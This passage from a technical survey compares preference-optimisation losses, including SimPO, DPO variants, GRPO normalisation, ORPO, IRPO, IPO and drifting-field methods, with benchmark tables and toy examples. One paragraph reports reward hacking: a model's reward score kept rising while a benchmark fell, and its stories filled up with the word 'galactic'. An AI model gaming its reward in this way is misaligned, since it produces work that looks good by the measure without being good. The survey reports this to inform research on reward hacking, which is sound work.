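The target margin γ is the lead that the preferred response should have over the rejected one. For one model, the best settings were β = 2 and γ = 1.6. The weight on a pair then falls to 0.5 when the preferred response leads by 0.8 in average log-probability, which makes its typical token 2.2 times as probable as one in the rejected response. Beyond that point the loss still favours a larger lead, but more weakly, whereas IPO reduces margins that exceed its target.

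The original experiments removed length normalisation and the target margin from SimPO one at a time, and a later appendix added each to DPO. The Base model was Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning, then trained on UltraFeedback. The Instruct model was Mistral's released chat model, trained on pairs of its own responses selected using a small ranking model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard.

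| Loss | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 10.3 | 23.0 | 14.7 |

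Removing length normalisation hurt SimPO the most, and the resulting models wrote long, repetitive text. Without a reference model or division by length, a long preferred response starts with a much lower score than a short rejected one, so training has to inflate the probability of long sequences to rank it higher. On held-out data, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

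The target margin γ helped the Base model more than the Instruct model. Raising γ steadily increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ordered correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the log-probability of preferred responses, so part of the extra margin came with the displacement described earlier.

Length normalisation brought DPO's score almost up to SimPO's on the Base model but lowered it by five points on the Instruct model. Meng and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback has a strong length bias, while the paired responses in the Instruct data have similar lengths. This explains why the Instruct model had little to gain, but not the drop in its score.

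### What division by length adds

For two responses of n tokens each, length-normalised DPO with coefficient β has the same loss as ordinary DPO with coefficient β/n. A β of 5 is therefore equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens and 0.01 for responses of 500. Longer responses are constrained less tightly to the reference model, and the gradient on each token's log-probability is smaller.

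In online training, dividing by length can encourage padding. The original form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each sampled response. If two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, each token of the longer one is pushed down a tenth as hard. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this trains the policy to write longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. Developers had often taken growing response length during training as a sign of better reasoning, but some of that growth may come from this bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the same division by length in several open implementations of PPO, although the published objective does not include it.

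Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. It stopped wrong answers from growing longer and maintained reasoning performance. Another option, which *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes as common in reinforcement learning libraries, averages over all tokens in the group, so each token counts equally whichever response it is in. SimPO's gradient also has a factor of 1/|y|, but it trains on a fixed dataset, so the policy cannot lower its loss by sampling a longer wrong answer.

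Length-normalised DPO has nevertheless become common in openly documented models. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on training its Tülu 3 models, compared it with SimPO and ordinary DPO, and only the length-normalised version improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the loss with β = 5 in experiments on the institute's OLMo 2. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies the loss to open models including OLMo 2, Apertus and SmolLM. However, it also describes ordinary DPO as inherently length-normalised, which the example above contradicts.

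*Olmo 3* (2025) presents DPO as a contrastive stage that can add abilities beyond those from supervised fine-tuning. Each of its training pairs contains an answer and a deliberately worse one. This approach comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which holds that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. All DPO training in that paper uses length normalisation. Both *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* and *When Data is the Algorithm* cite the Tülu 3 work for their choice of loss, so their choice is not independent evidence that this loss works better.

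### Leaving out the reference model

Length-normalised DPO becomes SimPO with γ = 0 if the reference model is uniform. Such a model gives each of V possible tokens the probability 1/V, so its average log-probability is −log V for a response of any length, and the reference terms cancel.

In one comparison on eight H100 processors, leaving out the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. DPO can match the memory saving by computing the reference log-probabilities in advance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* computes them for every pair before the first update, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory.

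The example with three responses shows the loss of the anchor more clearly. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With the same rewards and β at 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.512, 0.232 and 0.256. B's probability has more than doubled, but the wrong answer A is still more than twice as probable as B.

Meng and colleagues object to this kind of outcome in DPO. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. They call this a mismatch because the reference model isn't used to generate text. But the shared objective can require this result when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. SimPO instead trains the model to rank B above A regardless of their starting probabilities, which is better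 only if the reference model's low probability for B carries no useful information.

SimPO's loss does not limit how far the policy moves from the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely on small learning rates and varied data to keep the two close, and they measured a reasonably small KL divergence between them. They also warn that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

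Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.7 to 50.7 after SimPO. It fell to 49.8 after DPO, so the reference model in DPO's loss did not prevent the drop. A lower learning rate preserved more mathematical ability but slightly reduced chat performance. In a later experiment with better preference labels, adding a supervised term to SimPO raised the GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7 to 41.4.

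### ORPO and the odds ratio

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, dropped both the reference model and the separate supervised phase. They had found, as Tajwar and colleagues also did, that supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses raises the probability of rejected ones too. Their method adds a contrastive term to the supervised loss:

L_ORPO = −log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log[odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x)]), where odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x)).

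P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the method also normalises by length. With odds, the gradient with respect to a single token's logit no longer shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1, except through the weight that the loss gives the whole pair.

Dividing both probabilities by ten changes their odds ratio but not their ordinary ratio. If each response in the toy example is one token, the contrastive part of ORPO's loss is 0.27 for policy P and 0.39 for policy Q, while SimPO's loss is the same for both. As in Contrastive Preference Optimization, the supervised term separates the two policies much more strongly but also pulls the policy being trained toward imitation.

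A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback won 9.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 5.0% for Meta's chat version. Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the output of their Llama-2 model trained with DPO, so this result does not show that ORPO outperforms a working DPO model. In all four settings that Meng and colleagues tested, ORPO's length-controlled win rate was 0.4 to 11.8 points below DPO's. But ORPO often preserved mathematical ability better. With a Llama-3 base model, it scored 50.0 on GSM8K, compared with 38.7 for DPO and 31.5 for SimPO.

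Some of ORPO's weakness in chat came from combining supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one phase. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with the original method and got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8. When they ran supervised fine-tuning first and then trained with only ORPO's contrastive term, the rate was 24.1, close to DPO's 23.4.

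Gorbatovski and colleagues then gave ORPO an adjustable β and tuned all the methods over similar ranges. Among the contrastive losses, DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, scored 19.0 and 19.1 on Arena-Hard. SimPO and ORPO, which do not, scored 21.5 and 20.9, with an uncertainty of about two points either way for each. Across chat and mathematics tests, the researchers found no consistent difference in performance between losses that use a reference model and losses that use odds. This is better evidence than most papers that introduce a new loss offer, because the researchers varied one choice at a time and tuned every method.

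### When the reference model is weak

Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may do more harm than good, since their Mistral Base model did better with a smaller β. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 1–5% of the usual data for supervised fine-tuning, which should give a weaker reference model, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference model.

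Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, replace the reference model with information from the preference data. They imagine one unknown policy, π_w, that wrote the preferred responses and another, π_l, that wrote the rejected ones. A separate network, the discriminator, learns the probability d(x,y) that a response came from π_w. With s(x,y) = log[d(x,y) / (1 − d(x,y))], their loss is

L_IRPO = −log σ(β[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − β[s(x,y_w) − s(x,y_l)]).

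The second bracket works like SimPO's γ but differs for each pair. If d is 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.3 for the rejected one, the target lead in log-probability is 2.2.

Jang and colleagues derive this from a KL penalty toward π_w and a reward that falls as a response becomes more probable under π_l. Together these give an optimal policy proportional to (π_w/π_l) exp(r/β). The ratio π_w/π_l takes the place of the reference model, but it is not a language model. It equals 1 for any text that is equally probable under both policies, even gibberish with a tiny probability under each, so the formula lacks the preference for fluent text that a real reference model provides.

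The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The second Llama column uses labels from a stronger reward model.

| Method | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct, stronger labels | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.0 | 46.6 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| SimPO | 43.5 | 50.7 | 21.8 | 32.8 |
| IRPO | 40.0 | 48.3 | 12.9 | 28.1 |
| IRPO with length normalisation | 41.3 | 52.3 | 17.8 | 28.0 |

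Jang and colleagues report gains of up to 15.4 points over methods that need as little tuning. The largest gain is in raw win rate on Mistral-Instruct, where IRPO scored 38.1 and DPO scored 22.7. After length control, that gain is only 2.7 points. With length normalisation, IRPO beat DPO in all four settings but beat SimPO in only one. IRPO has one fewer hyperparameter to tune than SimPO, but developers also have to train the discriminator.

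Li, Lan and Qi (2025) raise a more basic objection to the reference model in *InSPO*. They consider a general objective that measures a policy by how often its responses beat responses drawn from the reference model. The best policy under that objective changes with the reference model, even though people's preferences stay the same. They prove that this dependence disappears if the policy can see the competing response before it answers. Their loss therefore replaces π(y_w|x) in DPO with π(y_w|x,y_l), and π(y_l|x) with π(y_l|x,y_w). In the toy example, the policy would have "Mars has one moon" in its context while it learns to answer "Two, Phobos and Deimos", but after training it would see only the question.

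The authors report consistent improvements for several methods in the DPO family. But the proof covers a policy that sees the competing response, which the policy given to users does not see. The loss also still contains the reference model and β, so the ideal policy's invariance does not carry over to training. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, seeing the competing response gives no theoretical advantage.

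### Comparing responses within a group

Online methods often sample several responses to each prompt and score all of them. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes anything that raises or lowers every reward for that prompt equally, including the constant that a Bradley-Terry reward model leaves undetermined. The difference from the mean is the response's advantage. (Leave-one-out methods average over only the other responses.) GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

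A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

InfoNCA instead turns the rewards into softmax weights. At the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, its push on each of the K responses is that response's weight minus 1/K. The table applies these methods to two groups of four rewards, with a softmax temperature of 1.

| Push on each response | Rewards 2, 1, 1, 0 | Rewards 1.1, 1, 1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
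| Reward minus the mean | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0.1, 0, 0, −0.1 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Softmax weight minus 1/4 | 0.28, −0.05, −0.05, −0.18 | 0.026, −0.001, −0.001, −0.024 |

Subtracting the mean preserves the size of the reward differences but discards whether the group as a whole is good, so the best of four bad answers is still pushed up. The softmax compares the exponentials of the rewards, so it concentrates on the top response and pushes even average responses down slightly.

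Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same update, although the differences in the second group are a tenth as large. This helps if the reward scale varies arbitrarily between prompts. But if the differences in the second group are only noise from a reward model, the policy learns from that noise as strongly as it learns from the differences in the first group. The version of GRPO in *OR Else* (2026) sets a minimum standard deviation to avoid dividing by a number near zero. Using K − 1 instead of K in the formula for the standard deviation also changes the result, from 1.41 to 1.22.

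For right-or-wrong rewards, the best-known objection is that the division gives very hard and very easy questions more weight relative to the rest, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. The GRPO objective given earlier contains the factor √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right responses. Without the division, this factor would be p(1 − p). The division therefore triples the weight of a question with one right response in eight, but only doubles that of an evenly split one. An evenly split question still has the largest total weight.

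The division also changes what training maximises. If we ignore clipping and the KL penalty and assume large groups, the undivided update follows the gradient of the success rate p. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead, a function that is steepest when p is near 0 or 1. This puts extra weight on questions that the policy rarely solves, which may be useful, and just as much on questions that it almost always solves.

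In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) relate three common methods by how they use the standard deviation of rewards within a group of responses. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero, because responses with the same reward provide no contrast.

Other papers defend the normalisation. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, credits it with keeping the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) justifies it by the local curvature of the objective. The main results for Dr. GRPO do not isolate the effect of this normalisation, because the method removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by length.

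Some recent work with preference reward models subtracts only the mean. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 responses per prompt. In clinical counselling, the reward model's score kept rising while an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training. Once every response in a group shares such a habit, comparing them with one another does not discourage it.

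## Moving generated samples toward preferred examples in feature space

All the losses so far depend on the probability the model assigns to a response. A one-step image generator, which turns random noise into a picture in a single pass through a network, has no practical way to compute this probability for its output. In 2026, several groups trained such generators by comparing each generated sample with good and bad examples, computing a small shift toward the good ones, and adjusting the network so that the same noise produces something closer to the shifted sample.

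### The drifting field

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, introduced the method for ordinary image generation, without preferences. Let x be a generated sample written as a vector, p the distribution of real data and q the distribution of the generator's own samples. The shift at x, called the drifting field, is

V(x) = V⁺(x) − V⁻(x), where

V⁺(x) = E_{y∼p}[k(x,y)(y − x)] / E_{y∼p}[k(x,y)],

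and V⁻ is the same expression with y drawn from q. The kernel k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖/τ) gives nearby examples more weight. Suppose the three responses about Mars were points on a line, with the wrong answer A at 0, the right answer B at 1 and the irrelevant remark C at 4. With τ = 1 and positive examples at B and C, a sample at A would put 95% of its weight on B.

The denominators are normalising constants, but they are much easier to handle than Z(x) because they are averages over the examples in a training batch. They make the weights on each side add to one, so the x terms cancel and the field becomes

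V(x) = μ⁺(x) − μ⁻(x),

the weighted average of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. If p and q are the same distribution, the two averages coincide and the field is zero everywhere. The converse fails for drifting fields in general, though Deng and colleagues give conditions under which a nearly zero field of their kind implies nearly matching distributions.

The loss is the squared distance between x and the target x + V(x), with the target held constant when computing the gradient, so a training step pushes x along V(x). Deng and colleagues compute the field on features from a pre-trained image encoder because the distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two pictures show similar things.

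*Drifting Field Policy* (2026) points out that the same loss works with any positive and negative distributions, and *CoDrift* (2026) applies it to offline reinforcement learning. The distributions could also be preferred and rejected examples, but a single pair gives a poor field. If B is the only positive example and A is the only negative one, V(x) is B − A, or +1, for every x. A sample at A moves to B, as intended, but a sample at B moves from 1 to 2, and a sample at C moves from 4 to 5, further from the right answer. As with a loss on the margin, the one comparison doesn't determine what should happen to C.

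### Drifting Preference Optimization

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, avoid relying on a single pair by sampling many images from the current generator. In the standard setup, one training step for a prompt goes as follows:

1. The current generator produces 24 images, and a frozen copy of the original generator produces 24 more from the same noise.
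2. A fixed encoder turns every image into a feature vector.
3. A reward model ranks the current generator's images. The program draws 12 pairs from them and puts the better image of each pair in a preferred set and the worse one in a rejected set. These sets are the "supports" of the field.
4. The preference field pulls each generated image toward the preferred set and pushes it away from the rejected set.
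5. The reference field pulls each image toward the frozen generator's images and pushes it away from the current generator's images.
6. The network trains toward the target z + η(V_pref + λV_ref), where z is the image's feature vector, η the step size and λ the weight on the reference field.

The reference field replaces the KL penalty in the shared objective. The gradient of that penalty depends on the log-densities of the two generators, which are intractable here, so Jiang and colleagues estimate the gradient's direction from samples.

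The method uses the reward only to rank images, so it works with rewards that have no gradient, such as a program that counts objects. Ranking discards the size of reward gaps, but an image's rank still affects which set it enters. The top image can only enter the preferred set, while one in the middle is about equally likely to enter either set.

### Why the field needs normalising

The program normalises both fields in the same way, first correcting for the scale of the encoder's features. If features typically lie 50 units apart, a kernel with a radius near 1 gives almost all the weight to the nearest example, and with another encoder the same radius might weight all examples equally. The program therefore divides distances by their average s, giving D_ij = ‖z_i − b_j‖/s for image i and example j, and rescales the features to match.

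It then computes an affinity for each image and example,

a_ij = √(softmax_j(−D_ij²/2ρ²) · softmax_i(−D_ij²/2ρ²)),

where ρ is the radius. The first softmax shares out each image's weight among the examples. The second shares out each example's weight among the images, which limits the influence of an example that lies close to many of them.

Because of the second softmax, an image's affinities to the preferred and rejected sets no longer have fixed totals. These totals are the affinity masses, m⁺ and m⁻. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.4, and that along one feature coordinate the nearby preferred examples average 101 and the rejected ones 100. Subtracting the two weighted sums directly would give 60.6 − 40 = 20.6, which mostly reflects where the encoder happens to put its zero. The method instead multiplies each sum by the other side's mass:

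V = m⁻ Σ_preferred a_j b_j − m⁺ Σ_rejected a_j b_j = m⁺m⁻(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

The result is now 0.24, and it stays the same if the zero point moves. But the product m⁺m⁻ is small when an image has only one kind of example nearby. With masses of 0.01 and 0.99, the product is about 1/25 of its value for an even split, so an image surrounded by rejected examples gets only a weak push. A larger radius includes more distant preferred examples, which is one reason to compute the field at several radii.

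Fields at different radii can differ greatly in size, so the program divides each field by its root-mean-square size over the batch before adding them, which keeps the largest from dominating. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this removes information about the size of the signal. Apart from the effect of a small floor in the denominator, it scales a nearly zero field to the same average size as a strong one, so noise can keep moving samples when little remains to learn. The division also keeps the reference field from strengthening much as the generator drifts further from its starting point, whereas the pull of a KL penalty does grow.

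### Results on image generators

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two text-to-image generators, SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. They trained with PickScore, a model of human preferences between images. The table gives average scores on 424 test prompts, including two measures not used in training. It uses Jiang and colleagues' multipliers.

| Method | SD-Turbo: PickScore ×100 | SD-Turbo: Aesthetic Score | SD-Turbo: ImageReward ×10 | SDXL-Turbo: PickScore ×100 | SDXL-Turbo: Aesthetic Score | SDXL-Turbo: ImageReward ×10 |
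|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.88 | 6.054 | 5.75 | 22.45 | 6.059 | 9.36 |
| DPO, adapted | 22.02 | 6.080 | 5.95 | 22.77 | 6.227 | 10.44 |
| GRPO, adapted | 21.98 | 6.077 | 6.08 | 22.50 | 6.077 | 9.57 |
| Drifting Preference Optimization | 23.49 | 6.485 | 9.54 | 23.66 | 6.717 | 12.46 |
| DRaFT, which uses the reward's gradient | 24.69 | 6.820 | 9.63 | 24.45 | 6.712 | 12.70 |

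Drifting Preference Optimization clearly beat the other methods that do not use the reward's gradient. Qwen3-VL, a separate model used to compare pairs of images, consistently rated its output above that of the one-step baselines. The comparison with DPO and GRPO is less informative than it looks because both methods need probabilities that these generators lack. Jiang and colleagues had to build substitutes from distances and artificial noise, and the adapted GRPO barely changed either model.

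DRaFT scored higher in most comparisons, but it has to pass gradients back through the reward model. With HPSv3, a large reward model, each update took 21.6 seconds with DRaFT and 6.2 seconds with drifting. Drifting also worked with GenEval, a checking program whose scores have no gradient. Separate drifting runs for each task raised SD-Turbo's score for counting objects from 33.8 to 42.5 and for placing them correctly from 8.0 to 13.0.

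The choice of features affected PickScore far more than the choice of kernel. Four kernels gave scores between 23.50 and 23.63, but computing the field on the generator's raw latent vectors gave 20.52, below the untrained model's score.

The reference field had a small effect. CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was 26.47 before training, 26.22 after training with the reference field and 25.88 after training without it. The field also did not prevent the generator from overfitting to the chosen reward. Training on CLIP score raised that score to 28.62 but cut ImageReward from 5.75 to 3.31.

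An offline version, which uses examples from a fixed dataset, did better than an adapted offline DPO in an initial experiment. Jiang and colleagues warn that it is more fragile, because many datasets have only one pair per prompt and the examples may be far from what the generator currently produces.

### From images to text

An ordinary language model can't use this update directly, because it generates text by choosing discrete tokens one at a time. A small change in the model's probabilities usually doesn't change which token is chosen, so features computed from finished text give the network no useful gradient. One workaround is to replace each token with an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. But the model would then have to take these averages as input when generating later tokens, although it was trained only on real tokens, and the gradient would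 have to pass back through the whole sequence. An ordinary language model also has less need for the feature-space update, because it can compute the exact log-probabilities that the DPO gradient requires.

Discrete diffusion language models are easier to adapt. They start from a corrupted sequence and predict all the missing tokens in parallel, over a few steps. In *Drifting Objectives for Refining Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026) feed blended embeddings from these predictions to a frozen encoder and apply the drifting loss to the resulting features. Their positive examples are real web text and their negative examples are the model's own output, so the experiment tests drifting on text but not preference training.

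The experiments started from a released 170-million-parameter model, MDLM, and measured the perplexity of its output with GPT-2 Large, where lower values mean that GPT-2 assigns the text higher probability. With 16 generation steps, fine-tuning with the feature-space loss lowered perplexity from 339 to 27, while continued training with the original loss left it at 338. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, and the output's entropy fell from 5.82 to 5.16, which indicates some loss of variety. When the encoder read the most probable token instead of a blend of tokens, and training used an approximate gradient, perplexity rose to 448.

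### How strongly to attract and repel

Oba and colleagues also varied the weights on the positive and negative averages. The table gives perplexity after a shorter training run.

| Attraction : repulsion | 4 generation steps | 8 generation steps | 16 generation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 726 | 232 | 107 |
| 2 : 1 | 691 | 219 | 107 |
| 1 : 1 | 729 | 167 | 68 |
| 1 : 2 | 16,996 | 19,554 | 19,168 |
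| 0 : 1 | 17,728 | 20,323 | 19,778 |

Balanced weights were clearly best at 8 and 16 steps. At 4 steps the first three settings performed about equally well, although Oba and colleagues describe the balanced field as best throughout. The two settings with more repulsion than attraction ruined the model, probably because when the positive and negative averages both lie near some point b, a 1:2 weighting pushes every sample by roughly −b, away from ordinary text, however good the sample already is.

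*ReLaDrift* (Otsuka, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) nevertheless uses a 2:1 weighting. Its model drafts a whole answer at once as a sequence of continuous vectors, then feeds the draft back through the same network to improve it. Only the final draft has to be converted to text, so the gradient never passes through a token. The positive examples are correct Sudoku solutions or, for GSM8K's school mathematics problems, short programs that another model wrote.

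The different weighting follows mainly from the number of samples. To save computation, Otsuka and colleagues generate only two answers per problem, x₁ and x₂, so each has the other as its only negative example. A single weight always normalises to 1, and the repulsion then grows with distance when it should fade. With one correct answer y, the balanced field on x₁ is

(y − x₁) − (x₂ − x₁) = y − x₂.

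If y is at 1 and the two samples are at 0.8 and 1.2, a full step moves them to 0.6 and 1.4. The gap doubles and keeps growing with every step. The 2:1 field on x₁ is 2(y − x₁) − (x₂ − x₁), which moves the pair as a whole toward y and leaves the gap unchanged.

The Sudoku results fit this account. With two samples per puzzle, balanced training solved no puzzles and 2:1 training solved 94.0% after 180 rounds of refinement. With four samples, the repulsion depends on distance again, and balanced training did better, solving 98.3% of puzzles against 92.9% for 2:1 training. On GSM8K, however, balanced training collapsed to 0% even with four samples. Otsuka and colleagues suggest this happens because each problem has several valid programs. Different samples can then move toward different programs, and the balanced field has no term that pulls a stray sample back.

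The drawback of the 2:1 weighting is that the field no longer vanishes when the two distributions match. It still pulls samples toward the nearest dense group of positive examples, which can reduce variety. This does no harm in a Sudoku with one solution, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, the original drifting work found that the same weighting made training fail on ImageNet. Oba and colleagues also wanted to match a whole distribution, and they kept up to 1,024 real and 1,024 generated examples in memory, so their balanced field did not have the two-sample problem.

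Oba and colleagues' poor result at 2:1 also doesn't directly test Otsuka and colleagues' choice, because the formulas differ as written in the papers. Oba and colleagues weight the averages, giving 2μ⁺ − μ⁻, while Otsuka and colleagues weight the displacements from the sample, giving 2μ⁺ − μ⁻ − x. Only the second formula has the −x term, which pulls a stray sample back.

The GSM8K results also show that repelling samples from one another can lower accuracy when several answers are right. Otsuka and colleagues run each generated program during training. If its result matches the most common answer among the given programs, they add it to the positive examples and stop it from repelling other samples. Without this check, accuracy after 16 rounds was 20.0% instead of 29.4%. An ordinary token-by-token model trained on the same problems reached 72.3%, but only 0.5% on Sudoku.

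## Matching the gap between two rewards

When every annotator prefers the same response, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Some related methods instead set a finite target for the margin. The target can be one number for all pairs or the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses.

### Unanimous preferences and the KL penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the problem by writing RLHF and DPO in a common form. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the share of annotators who prefer y to y′, and let μ be the distribution that the competing responses come from. The objective is

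maximise over π:  E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y sampled from the policy and y′ from μ. The function Ψ sets how much each level of preference counts. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), then Ψ(p) is the reward difference r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

This choice of Ψ magnifies small differences in agreement near certainty. Going from 99% to 99.6% agreement raises Ψ by about 1, as much as going from 50% to 73%. At 100% Ψ is infinite, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability however large β is. The KL penalty therefore gets weaker as annotators come closer to agreeing.

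A small sample can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer B to A and a dataset records three of their opinions, all three will favour B about half the time.

Ordinary RLHF has the same problem in principle, since a reward model can fit a unanimous pair perfectly only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects the policy, and that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model. Stopping training early can restore some of the protection.

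Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. DPO's loss then reaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the preferred ones have any probability above zero. A policy that almost always produces text from outside the dataset can meet this condition. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change where training ends up.

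They also analyse a simple model that draws every word independently from one distribution. Suppose its vocabulary is "only", "one" and "two", all equally likely at first. The preferred answer is "only two" and the rejected answer is "only one". The shared word cancels from the margin, so DPO raises the score of "two" and lowers that of "one" by the same amount. With β at 1, the probabilities change as follows.

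| Margin | "only two" (preferred) | "only one" (rejected) | "two two" (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.057 | 0.257 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.751 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 |

The preferred answer's probability rises at first, but it falls below its starting value once the margin passes about 3.7. By then the model mostly repeats the word that distinguishes the two answers. A target of 1 or 2 would have stopped training while the preferred answer's probability was still above its starting value, although "two two" would already have been the most probable of the three.

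### One target for every pair

Azar and colleagues remedy this by setting Ψ(p) = p, which can't exceed 1, and call the method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The policy now maximises the average probability that its response beats one from μ, minus the KL penalty. The probability w(y) that y beats a response drawn from μ takes the place of the reward, and the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β). Two win probabilities differ by at most 1, so the margin between two responses can't exceed 1 at the optimum.

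Azar and colleagues train directly on the recorded comparisons, which avoids the separate model needed to estimate w(y) for every response. Let h be the margin m divided by β. For two responses in a given order, the loss is (h − I/β)², where I is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. They prove that, averaged over pairs from μ, this loss differs only by a constant from that of fitting h to the true difference in win probabilities.

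Each comparison can be read in two orders. With the winner first, the loss is (h − 1/β)². With the loser first, h changes sign and the target is zero, so the loss is h². The sum of the two is 2(h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, which leads to the usual form, also given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024):

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))².

The target for the margin m is therefore ½. (The target of 1 in the version by Tang and colleagues amounts to doubling β.) If annotators compare one pair many times and a share p of them prefer B, the average loss is lowest at these margins:

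| Share preferring B | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

Under IPO, a unanimous pair gets almost the same margin as a pair with 99% agreement. Halving β still doubles the change in the log probability ratio.

Azar and colleagues also prove that the averaged loss has a unique minimum if μ and the reference model can produce the same set of responses. If each response has its own softmax score s(y), the curvature of the loss comes from the sum of μ(y)μ(y′)(s(y) − s(y′))² over all pairs. The loss therefore curves upward along every change in the scores except adding the same amount to all of them, which leaves the policy unchanged.

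The condition on μ fails in the example with three responses because the data contain only A and B. Like DPO, IPO therefore can't distinguish policies P and Q, and with β at 0.5 its loss is zero for both. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the more general criticism that IPO keeps the ratio of two probabilities near its reference value, but not the probabilities themselves.

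A fixed target also ignores how much better one response is than another. Fisch and colleagues consider three responses, where the second beats the first and the third beats the second. With a target of 1 for each pair, the third ends up 2 above the first. Adding a comparison in which the third beats the first should strengthen the policy's preference for the third. But the new pair also has a target of 1, and the best compromise puts neighbouring responses ⅔ apart, so the total gap shrinks from 2 to 1⅓.

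The target may also be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's loss can be zero while the rejected response is still more probable, which happens when the reference model favours that response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability. In the earlier variant of the toy example, where the reference model strongly favours A, a target of 1 for h would leave A more probable than B, just as the shared objective did. But with IPO, this outcome depends on one constant that does not vary with the quality of the two responses.

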